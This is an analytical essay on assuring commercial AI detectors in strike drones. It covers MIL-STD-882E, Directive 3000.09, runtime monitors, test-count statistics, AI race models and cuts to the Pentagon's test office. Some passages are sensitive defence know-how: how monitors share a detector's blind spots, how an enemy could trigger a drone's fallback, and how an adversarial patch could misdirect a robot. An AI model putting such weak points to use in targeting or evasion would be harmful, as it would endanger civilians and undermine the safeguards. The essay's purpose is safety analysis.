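The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers hardware and software from design to disposal. The current version is revision E, from 2012, with changes from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The standard's definition of software includes COTS products, so a programme cannot skip the safety analysis just because it bought the code.

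Engineers first list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. In the strike drone described earlier, which looks for trucks, the battery could catch fire in storage, for example, the fuze could arm on the launcher, or the object detector could label a tractor as a truck. Engineers should draw on accident records and experience with similar systems, and consider harm to the public as well as to troops, according to a 2012 briefing that NDIA, an American defence-industry association, published on the standard.

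They then rate how bad the result could be. A strike on a farmer's tractor falls in the worst of the four severity categories, "catastrophic", which includes any death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more.

For hardware, engineers also estimate how often the accident would happen. They can test a fuze spring thousands of times and count the breakages. Software doesn't wear out like a spring, but it fails whenever it receives an input it handles wrongly. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, explains that the standard therefore assesses software by the severity of the accident and how much control the software has over the hardware. Together these give a criticality index, which sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs. The table shows the result when a mistake could kill someone.

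| Control the software has | Example on the drone | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It acts, and nothing can step in in time | It picks a truck and dives after the radio link has dropped | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing |
| 2. It acts, but a person or separate mechanism has time to stop it | The operator can call off the dive | 1 | The same |
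| 3. It needs someone or something else to complete the action, and independent safeguards exist | The warhead arms only after the operator confirms and a separate circuit checks the location | 2 | As above, without the analysis of code |
| 4. It only informs a decision | It suggests which road to search | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing |
| 5. It has no effect on safety | It logs battery use | 5 | None specific to safety |

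Moving a detector from the first row to the third saves a programme a lot of work, but the programme cannot make that move just by adding an "approve" button. The safeguards have to be independent, and an operator who sees only the detector's own camera image does not provide an independent check.

The next step is to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the ways to do it. The best is to choose a design without the hazard, such as a drone that carries a camera and no warhead. The next best is to change the design to lower the risk, followed by adding safety devices and then warnings. Procedures and training rank last because they depend on operators remembering them, even when tired. Engineers then test whether the measures work.

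Some risk always remains, and an official has to accept it in writing. Programme managers can accept low and medium risks, while high risks go to the senior acquisition official of the Army, Navy or Air Force. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's future users must also agree, but no one represents the people who live near the target.

If a team leaves out some of the required software work, it must assign a risk level to the gap, according to NDIA's briefing on the software steps. At index 1, that level is "high". The standard therefore allows a detector that nobody could analyse, provided a more senior official accepts the risk. The official may do so for a good reason, such as a unit having no other defence, or merely to meet a deadline.

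Much of the safety analysis is also optional. According to ANSI's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a contract that cites the standard without naming specific tasks makes only two of its sections mandatory, the definitions and the basic steps. Detailed studies, such as an analysis of what happens when each function fails, are separate tasks that the programme office has to order and pay for.

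### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. A specific group can be a particular column of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator confirms one truck as the target, but autonomous if the operator tells it to find and hit any military truck in a valley.

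Both kinds need thorough hardware and software checks and realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever procurement route the programme uses. They also need system safety work under MIL-STD-882E. They must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator. Their screens must show operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. Changes made after the first round of operational testing need new checks to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features.

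Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive counts a prototype as fielded once troops use it in operations, so calling a weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from the second approval. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings, the officials must approve it again. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship.

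The directive leaves room for judgement at important points. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it never explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The under secretary for research must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself gives no figures for them.

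The 2023 text was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending in July. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for such weapons. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive those requirements.

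### Where a commercial component breaks the procedure

An integrator who applies these steps to a commercial detector gets stuck at the level-of-rigour step. Because the detector can cause a death, the team has to analyse its requirements, design and code. But the vendor wrote no requirements for recognising military trucks and may treat the design as a trade secret. If the model is closed, the team cannot even inspect the weights.

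An open model solves only part of this. Its code may be a few thousand lines of arithmetic that any competent engineer can check, but what it has learned about how a truck looks is stored in millions of weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them that the model fails at dusk. A custom neural network has the same problem, though its developer at least knows how it was trained.

Integrators usually don't know what data a commercial model was trained on. If a detector was trained on dashboard-camera footage from Californian cities, the footage probably included few tractors and none from above, but an integrator who doesn't know this may spend the test budget on other gaps. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models and important datasets they use to write or test software. These records help trace bugs in the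 integrator's own code, but they don't include the training history of a model that someone else built.

MIL-STD-882 requires engineers to manage risks for as long as a system is in service, which is difficult when a vendor's update can replace the model overnight. A contract can largely prevent this. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 calls for terms that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists "materially modify" among the actions those terms cover. With an open model, the integrator can keep a copy and never change it.

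A frozen model also keeps its faults. Directive 3000.09 requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and the buyer of a closed model needs the vendor for that. After each correction, the question is how much to retest. For weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told the armed services in September 2026 not to repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). That rule is sensible for new paint or a stronger bracket, but without rerunning the tests, it is hard to know whether retraining a neural network has created a new risk.

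### How airliners use chips that nobody can fully inspect

Civil aviation dealt with a similar problem long before military AI. Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight-control computers, each with three different commercial processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. A design flaw in one company's chip therefore affects only a third of the calculations. All the processors run the same program, translated for each chip by different software, so a mistake in the original program could still affect them all.

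Newer chips are harder to analyse. A multi-core processor runs several programs at once, and because they share memory, one can slow down another. Chip makers, who sell mostly to other industries, rarely give an aircraft supplier a chip's full internal design. In 2016 the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of aviation regulators, published CAST-32A, a paper that allows suppliers to handle failures inside such a chip with a "safety net" outside it. European regulators turned the paper into formal guidance in 2022, and American regulators did so in 2024.

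To build a safety net, engineers assume that the chip will eventually malfunction and put protections around it. Suppose the chip controls the elevator, the surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. The chip must send a signal to a separate timer 50 times a second, and if a signal is late, the timer cuts the chip off. Another circuit blocks any command that would move the elevator dangerously fast. A second computer, with a different processor, calculates the same command, and if the two results differ too much, the system disconnects both computers and hands control to a backup or to the pilot. Engineers then deliberately freeze the chip or corrupt its output to check that the protections respond in time.

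Even with the safety net, suppliers still have to show that their software works on the chip and that programs do not delay each other too much. Under the target regulators set, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

The same approach works well for the drone's commercial computing board, since a board that freezes or overheats misses its signals just as an aircraft chip does. It works less well for the detector. When a detector mistakes a tractor for a truck, its output still arrives on time and in the normal format, so the timer and the circuit don't register a fault. The aircraft also has a second computer that can work out the right command from a known formula, but nobody has a simple formula for recognising trucks, which is why the integrator uses a neural network. Protections around a detector therefore have to rely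 on things that are easier to check, such as where the drone is, how long it has been flying, and whether a person agrees.

### Safety layers for an object detector

An input check tests each image for distribution shift before the system uses the detector's output. A basic version measures brightness and blur and rejects images outside the range in which the detector did well in tests. A more advanced version converts the image into a list of numbers that describe its content and measures how far they are from those of familiar images. If the vendor keeps the training data secret, the integrator has to build its own set of familiar images from test flights. The check can catch fog, snow or a dirty lens, but it will probably not flag a tractor in clear daylight, because nothing about the image is unusual.

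The drone's runtime monitor might run on a separate chip and apply a few rules, such as a limit on how steeply the drone may dive and a requirement that the board send a new position ten times a second. If the drone breaks a rule, the monitor switches to a simple fallback that disarms the warhead and makes the drone climb. Engineers can test a program this small far more thoroughly than a neural network. But the fallback has to be safe too, so it can't let the drone fall on a village with a live warhead. An enemy who learns the rules can also trigger the fallback to stop an attack.

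Limits on area, time and target type give the drone fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose the detector mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military truck. If the drone searches for ten minutes and passes 30 civilian vehicles, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one such mistake (1 − 0.99^30). If a timer ends the search after two minutes and six vehicles, the chance falls to about 6 percent with the same detector. A timer is hard to fool because it needs only a clock. An area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam or mislead. A limit on target type does little if it relies on the detector's own label, but a rangefinder could help the drone reject anything shorter than six metres.

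A second sensor helps most if it works differently from the first. A thermal camera measures heat, so low sun that washes out an ordinary picture affects it much less. It can also tell a running truck from a painted wooden decoy. It is less useful for telling a truck from a tractor, because both have hot engines. If the drone attacks only when both sensors agree, it will miss more real targets. If each sensor independently recognises 90 percent of trucks, the drone will attack only 81 percent of them.

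Human confirmation can catch mistakes that no engineer foresaw, such as targeting a truck full of schoolchildren. It works better if the operator has information from a source other than the detector. The American armed forces may come to depend on this layer less. Their revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Currently, a person starts it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Who starts the action matters if the person is distracted, because an attack started by AI would go ahead, while one that required the operator to press a button would not.

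### How much a monitor helps

Suppose a detector picks the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 engagements. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these errors leaves 2. If the monitor shares the detector's blind spots and catches only half, 10 remain. Both figures assume that the detector errs as often in battle as in tests and that every alarm leads to a safe abort. They also leave out attacks on correct targets that the monitor calls off by mistake.

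A monitor's catch rate can easily drop from 90 percent to 50 percent. Suppose 9 of the detector's 20 errors happen in low sun, which affects both the detector and the monitor. The monitor misses all 9 and catches about 10 of the other 11, so about 10 errors go uncaught. A test in good light would still show a 90 percent catch rate.

A second monitor of the same kind would barely help. It would probably catch the one error that the first missed in good light, but it would still miss the 9 in low sun. If the two monitors failed independently, the second would cut the errors from 2 in 1,000 to 0.2 in 1,000. An integrator with money for one more part should therefore buy a thermal camera rather than a second monitor.

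### How many tests are enough

An army might want to know that its drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999^*n*. That chance drops below 5 percent at 2,995 trials, so that many trials without a failure support the claim with 95 percent confidence. If there is one failure, the army needs about 4,740 trials in total.

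At 50 trials a day, 2,995 trials take 60 days. A programme with only 30 days can run 1,500, which support a claimed failure rate of only about 1 in 500, even if no trial fails. The Pentagon wants to give users new AI models within 30 days of release, but the trials may have to start again each time the model changes.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, resemble real use, and all test the same system, and that somebody notices every failure. Independence is especially hard to achieve, because 50 dives at one truck on one sunny afternoon give little evidence of how the system performs in rain. If results from the same day are even slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces the 1,500 trials to the equivalent of about 250, which would support a claim of only about 1 in 85.

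Engineers can run a new model on video from earlier trials and find out within hours whether it still recognises the trucks that the old one did. The directive calls for automated tests of this kind whenever feasible. But the video shows only the original flight, so it cannot show what would have happened if the new model had steered the drone towards something else.

Safety layers also seem to reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing that a detector errs less than 1 percent of the time requires 299 trials without an error. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 10 percent of the detector's errors requires 29 errors, all caught. Multiplying the two rates gives an uncaught error rate of less than 1 in 1,000 after only 328 trials, although the confidence in that figure may be as low as 90 percent.

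The 29 errors are hard to collect. A detector that errs less than 1 percent of the time would take about 2,900 flights or more to produce them, so testers have to create errors artificially, for example by altering images. The test result is reliable only if these artificial errors resemble real ones. If nobody thinks to imitate low sun, the monitor can pass its test and still fail on a winter afternoon. Controlled tests provide measured error rates for real models, which are a better starting point than the invented 2 percent but do not remove this problem.

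### Which assurance methods suit AI

Researchers disagree about whether established safety engineering can handle AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that it can and must. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while discarding its content.

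AI developers often call a model safe if it follows its makers' intentions, rather than if it does no harm in a particular use. A company may report that its red team spent weeks trying to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. That testing is worth doing, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would link an army's intelligence report to the wrong building.

Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their case on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should measure a risk, but that in a democracy society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no public body has agreed on such a limit for AI. In their view, companies have made that decision themselves and used a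 supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.

Somebody has to choose the acceptable failure rate before the tests begin, because a team that chooses it afterwards can pick whatever rate the model achieved. The figure of 2,995 trials means something only because the army first decided that 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

Their rejection of average human performance as a safety limit is only partly convincing. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This matters when an army buys thousands of copies of one detector, because identical drones may all make the same mistake on the same evening, while tired soldiers make different ones. But a commander choosing between a drone and an artillery barrage needs to know which is more likely to kill a civilian. That comparison should be made alongside a hazard analysis, though it cannot replace one.

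The opposing view is that the old methods do not suit AI. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that many test and safety processes assume deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and can be insufficient for AI. They point out that a tiny change to an image can greatly change a neural network's answer, that testers cannot try every situation, and that a system's performance can decline after fielding as its surroundings change.

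The old safety methods fail on neural networks mainly because nobody can write down exactly what a truck, for example, looks like and then check the weights against that description. MIL-STD-882 expects engineers to find faults by analysing design and code, but such analysis reveals little about a neural network. Lack of determinism is a lesser difficulty, since a drone's detector with frozen weights can be deterministic and still mistake a tractor for a truck every time it sees one at dusk.

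In the method Kapusta and colleagues propose, a programme starts from the broad claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what its users intend, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. The team breaks this into smaller claims and collects evidence for each, such as test results or records of the training data. After the system is fielded, the team rechecks the evidence at intervals and whenever something important changes. For example, a drone tested in summer would need new evidence before being used in winter.

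The method also brings separate specialists together. In one of the paper's examples, a security team tests a robot's software for ordinary weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot without discovering that a specially printed patch in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

Kapusta and colleagues have the better argument on continuous checks, which suit a component that changes every few months. But they report no trial showing that their proposal catches more faults or saves time. They also leave each programme to decide which risks are unacceptable, which is the gap that worries Khlaaf and Myers West. Kapusta and colleagues concede that developers often ignore the existing safety literature, although much of it could apply to AI.

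The two approaches are easier to combine than the argument makes them seem. Established methods work for the drone's fuze, radio, computing board and runtime monitor. The detector needs statistical tests against a limit fixed in advance, then regular checks in service, which people must keep doing for years after the purchase. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects in 2026, three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

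## Theory: why deadlines and fixed budgets cut safety work first

A programme office can know which tests and safety layers a weapon needs, consider them important, and still leave some out. It has a delivery date and a budget, and when other work overruns, safety work is usually the easiest thing to cut. It is hard to say how much of this cutting is a mistake, because waiting for tests also has drawbacks, especially in a war.

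### How a schedule squeezes safety work

People can see whether a weapon arrived on time, but they can't see an accident that a test prevented. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy adds to this imbalance by telling the department's AI office to rank a wide range of projects "by speed and impact". A project may drop in that ranking if its manager spends three months on tests that find nothing wrong, and it may drop further if the tests find a serious fault that engineers have to fix.

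Safety work also comes late, since engineers can't test a complete weapon until somebody has assembled it. Suppose a programme has 24 months, with 18 for integration and 6 for tests. If integration runs a sixth over, to 21 months, and the delivery date stays the same, testing loses half its time.

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes how schedule pressure led to reduced testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with rotors that tilt. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

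Late tests are also less useful because a fault found then may cost too much to fix. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives the example of an early control screen for the Patriot air defence system. In user tests, Army engineering psychologist John Hawley found the screen so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the screen anyway because, by his account, it had already spent so much money on it.

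Neither the V-22 nor the Patriot was a commercial product, so deadline pressure affects custom weapons too. Buying commercially adds a budget problem. In the earlier example of 2,000 drones, the commercial parts cost $2 million and the safety work $12 million. A manager who based the budget on the vendor's price would have to ask for a new total of $14 million, seven times the original budget.

*Machine Failing* cites research on military aviation mishaps that puts 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage. For a commercial detector, that stage is over before the buyer is involved. *Machine Failing* also warns that when an integrator fits such software into a weapon, acting on what soldiers learn may cost too much, but notes that commercial firms have more practice at revising software as they go.

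The office that saves the money seldom suffers the consequences of a failure. Soldiers and civilians suffer the injuries, another part of the military may pay for the repairs, and the manager may have changed jobs by then. Contractors have similar incentives, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), because defence purchasing rewards timely delivery and performance but offers no meaningful reward for assurance. The committee heard that security flaws have no noticeable effect on a defence contractor's market position, while leading commercial firms count assurance among their top business concerns. Because hard data are scarce, the committee relied largely on briefings and its members' experience. If the committee is right, commercial vendors may take more care over their software than defence contractors do, but they take that care over the uses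 their civilian customers pay for.

### A small model of testing time

A simple model with invented numbers shows when cutting tests is a mistake. Each month of delay costs an army 10 units, in money or in lost military advantage. A serious failure costs 1,000. Without tests, the chance of failure is 10 percent, and every three months of testing divide it by *e*, about 2.7. The expected total cost of testing for *t* months is then

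*C*(*t*) = *dt* + *bFp* × *e*^(−*t*/3)

where *d* is the monthly cost of delay, *F* the cost of a failure, *p* the initial chance of one, and *b* the share of the failure's cost that the buyer bears. The first month of testing brings the largest drop in risk, and each later month brings less. The buyer should stop when another month would save less than it costs, which gives

*t* = 3 ln(*bFp* / 3*d*)

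or no testing at all if the fraction in brackets is below 1.

| Situation | Monthly cost of delay | Buyer's share of failure cost | Best testing time for the buyer | Chance of failure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | 10 | All | 3.6 months | 3% |
| Urgent purchase | 20 | All | 1.5 months | 6% |
| Emergency | 40 | All | None | 10% |
| Shifted costs | 10 | One fifth | None | 10% |

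An outside observer couldn't tell the bottom two rows apart, because both armies field an untested weapon. In the emergency, that is the right decision, because even the first month of tests would cost more than it saves. With shifted costs, fielding the weapon untested is right only for the buyer. Skipping the tests lowers the buyer's expected cost from 42 units to 20 but raises the total for everyone from 66 to 100. In this example, the buyer skips the tests whenever it bears less than 30 percent of the cost of a failure.

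The model leaves out a lot. Real tests don't reduce risk on a smooth curve, and an army may not know whether its initial chance of failure is 1 percent or 30 percent. Testing is the main way to find out, so an office that skips tests because the risk seems low may never learn that its estimate was too low.

### Racing against a rival

Competition can make delay more harmful. Suppose two armies each test their drones for 3.6 months, and then fear of the other's progress doubles the harm each expects from a month of delay, from 10 to 20. Both cut their tests to 1.5 months and field their drones two months earlier. Neither gains a lead, and each now has a 6 percent chance of failure instead of 3 percent.

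*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams will cut safety when *n* of them race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

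If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the extra risk costs it *ε*. Gain and loss balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

with a maximum of 1. At that level, no team can do better by changing its safety alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

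If the two teams in the race know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risk to stay ahead. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm that can't see whether its rival has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself. Military secrecy could therefore either reduce the risks that rivals take or make it harder for them to stop racing.

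Armstrong and colleagues say their model can extend to other races, especially those with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. The model fits drone purchases loosely. An army that gets a good object detector six months after its enemy still has a useful detector, and a faulty drone harms its owner and the people nearby without ruining the enemy. Both differences should make cutting corners less attractive than in the model. But the teams in the model suffer fully from their own disasters and still take the risk, so a race can reduce safety even where nobody shifts the harm onto others.

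Scharre doubts that there is an AI arms race in the strict sense. A common definition of an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, and he cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. His main argument doesn't depend on those figures, which are now old. If officials believe they are in a race, they may field a weapon before it is ready, whether or not the rival is doing the same. Scharre therefore advises governments not to talk of an AI arms race, since a rival that hears such talk may cut its own tests. Hegseth, by contrast, called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" in the January 2026 strategy.

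The V-22 is better evidence for the effect of deadlines than for this argument. Its manager blamed a funding date, and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor in his account. His other main example, the F-35 fighter, suggests that a slow programme can still rush its tests. It went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from first concept to first deployment.

When the stakes seem high enough, dropping safeguards can look rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues this for countries that see coming second to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work, as an infinite loss. In the testing model, a much smaller loss is enough, since a buyer skips all tests once it loses more than about 33 units for each month of delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely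 to race too. If that also holds for weapons, an army that hurries creates some of the pressure it is under to hurry.

Khlaaf and Myers West call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Once warnings about China have lowered safety standards, the military fields AI that performs badly or that an enemy can exploit, for example by tampering with the public data that developers train it on. The response to the warnings thus causes the American weakness against China that they predicted.

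Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that a race doesn't have to lower standards, because Chauncey Starr developed his limits for nuclear risk during the Cold War. The historical point is fair, but Starr's limits were for civilian power plants, which the military did not need in combat. The last step of the prophecy, that lowered standards put America at a disadvantage, is the least certain. Khlaaf and Myers West say only that this "may" happen, and they don't measure whether the failures would outweigh the benefit of having the systems sooner.

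### The case for moving faster

Armies have strong reasons to test. A drone that misses its target wastes money and may get its operators killed, and Scharre notes that equipment built to military specifications is often tougher than its commercial equivalent. But while a unit whose drones fail to explode will complain at once, the family of a farmer killed by mistake has no way to reach the programme office. An army that responds to complaints from its own troops may therefore test carefully for missed targets but much less carefully for strikes on the wrong target.

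Armed forces also accept accidents as part of their work. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. Commanders weigh such losses against the capability they would otherwise lack.

Delay can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a system for jamming enemy drones would save five soldiers a month, and its failure would kill 20. Three months of tests would cut the chance of failure from 10 percent to 3.7 percent, which would save about one life on average, but 15 soldiers would die during those months. The army should send the system to the front and test it there.

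A strike drone in a peacetime warehouse is different, because delaying it three months for tests leads to no deaths unless a war starts in those months. Hegseth tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which in the model means assuming for every purchase that delay does as much harm as it would in wartime. The US Navy's AI strategy repeats his claim that slowness is the greater risk, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. He has a point about preparation, since an army that starts testing only when war begins will be late. But officials mostly have to guess how much harm a peacetime delay would do, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect them to guess high. Nobody knows how much AI weapons will matter in battle, so a policymaker who fears investing too little may overestimate them.

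Early fielding can shorten the wait and replace some tests. The January strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". *Machine Failing* supports the general idea. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because its software lost precision when the computer ran for too long. Specialists had a correction but had not made it a priority, because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer on for so long. They might have learned otherwise through closer contact with the soldiers. According to the study, software that the Air Force's Kessel Run unit kept revising also reduced risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

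Feedback works best for faults that users notice and survive. Operators will report a frozen screen the same day. But if a drone hits a tractor behind enemy lines, the operators may record it as a destroyed truck, and the developers will then retrain the detector on that mistake. Only evidence from the war can show how well feedback has worked in Ukraine.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Wartime urgency, shifted costs and fear of a rival can all lead to cancelled tests, so counting them can't show which cause was responsible. The timing of the cancellations would help. If urgency is the reason, testing should shrink most for equipment on its way to the front and recover when the fighting stops. If budgets and deadlines are the reason, cancellations should rise as a funding date approaches, even for weapons that nobody needs soon. If fear of a rival is the reason, cuts should follow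 news of the rival's latest weapon, even in programmes whose deadlines have not changed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the last of these. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs, choosing each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Since the players bore the risk themselves, shifting risk to others can't explain their choices.

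The researchers found no support for the hypotheses they had planned to test. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. They found the effect of the opponent's moves only in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. People playing a game may also behave differently from officials buying weapons.

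A researcher could detect shifted costs by comparing two offices that buy the same kind of drone with equal urgency, one of which keeps paying for accidents and repairs after delivery while the other stops paying once it hands the drone over. If the second office tests much less, shifted costs are the likely reason. MIL-STD-882 requires officials to sign risk acceptances, and one in which they weighed the danger against the harm of waiting would suggest a deliberate choice. If a test disappeared from the schedule without explanation, that would suggest the office dropped it to meet the deadline without weighing the risk.

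## Audits and official reviews: what has happened to testing and safety staff

A programme office may drop a test without leaving a record, but auditors can count the staff who oversee testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published five reviews between December 2025 and October 2026 that bear on the Pentagon's testing or its AI. They document deep cuts at the main independent test office and a responsible AI team with most of its positions vacant. None identifies a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of these shortages. Three of the five cover all kinds of weapons, so they are evidence about commercial AI only to the extent that it passes through the same offices.

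### The cut to the operational test office

DOT&E oversees operational tests, which the Army, Navy and Air Force usually run through their own test organisations. DOT&E's action officers, each responsible for several programmes, check whether the planned tests are realistic and whether the results support the claims made for the weapon. They do the same for live-fire tests, which measure how much damage a weapon can survive and inflict.

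On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found non-essential functions that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

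That saving comes to more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts, so he must have expected most of it to come from elsewhere, presumably from contractors. Military Times reports that the order gave the office seven days to end contractor support. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that analysed test results for DOT&E and managed the data. GAO's June review of the reorganisation, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the work stoppage disrupted the action officers' access to test data for about two months.

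The office later recovered some posts and had 45 by September 2025, about a third of the original number. The recovery was uneven, as GAO's count of authorised civilian posts shows:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
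| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May column adds up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because it leaves out two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of them covered policy and emerging technologies, so it would probably have handled questions about AI. The cyber team is almost back to its old size, while the land team has about a quarter of its former posts. DOT&E may therefore be more likely to notice that an enemy could tamper with a ground robot's software than to notice that the robot cannot tell a truck from a tractor.

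The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. Some programmes left the list because they had finished their tests, merged with others or been cancelled. DOT&E removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them, and only those removals could be a response to the loss of staff. A programme that leaves the list may still be tested by its own armed service, but without DOT&E's independent oversight.

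DOT&E's programme list shrank by less than its staff did. The office went from 265 programmes and 126 posts, or about two programmes per post, to 173 programmes and 45 posts, or nearly four. This ratio is crude because some posts are administrative and neither staffing figure includes contractors. But it fits what action officers told GAO about having more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the fields in which the office lacked expertise. That gap could matter for drones with commercial radios and a single satellite-navigation module, since jamming is one of the main ways to defeat them.

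The officers also said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. They had just lost many of their colleagues, which gives them a reason to stress the damage, but they also know the work better than anyone else GAO could have asked. GAO found a risk but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because the audit ran from January to June 2026, which left little time for consequences to appear, and undocumented shortfalls are hard to find in the office's own records.

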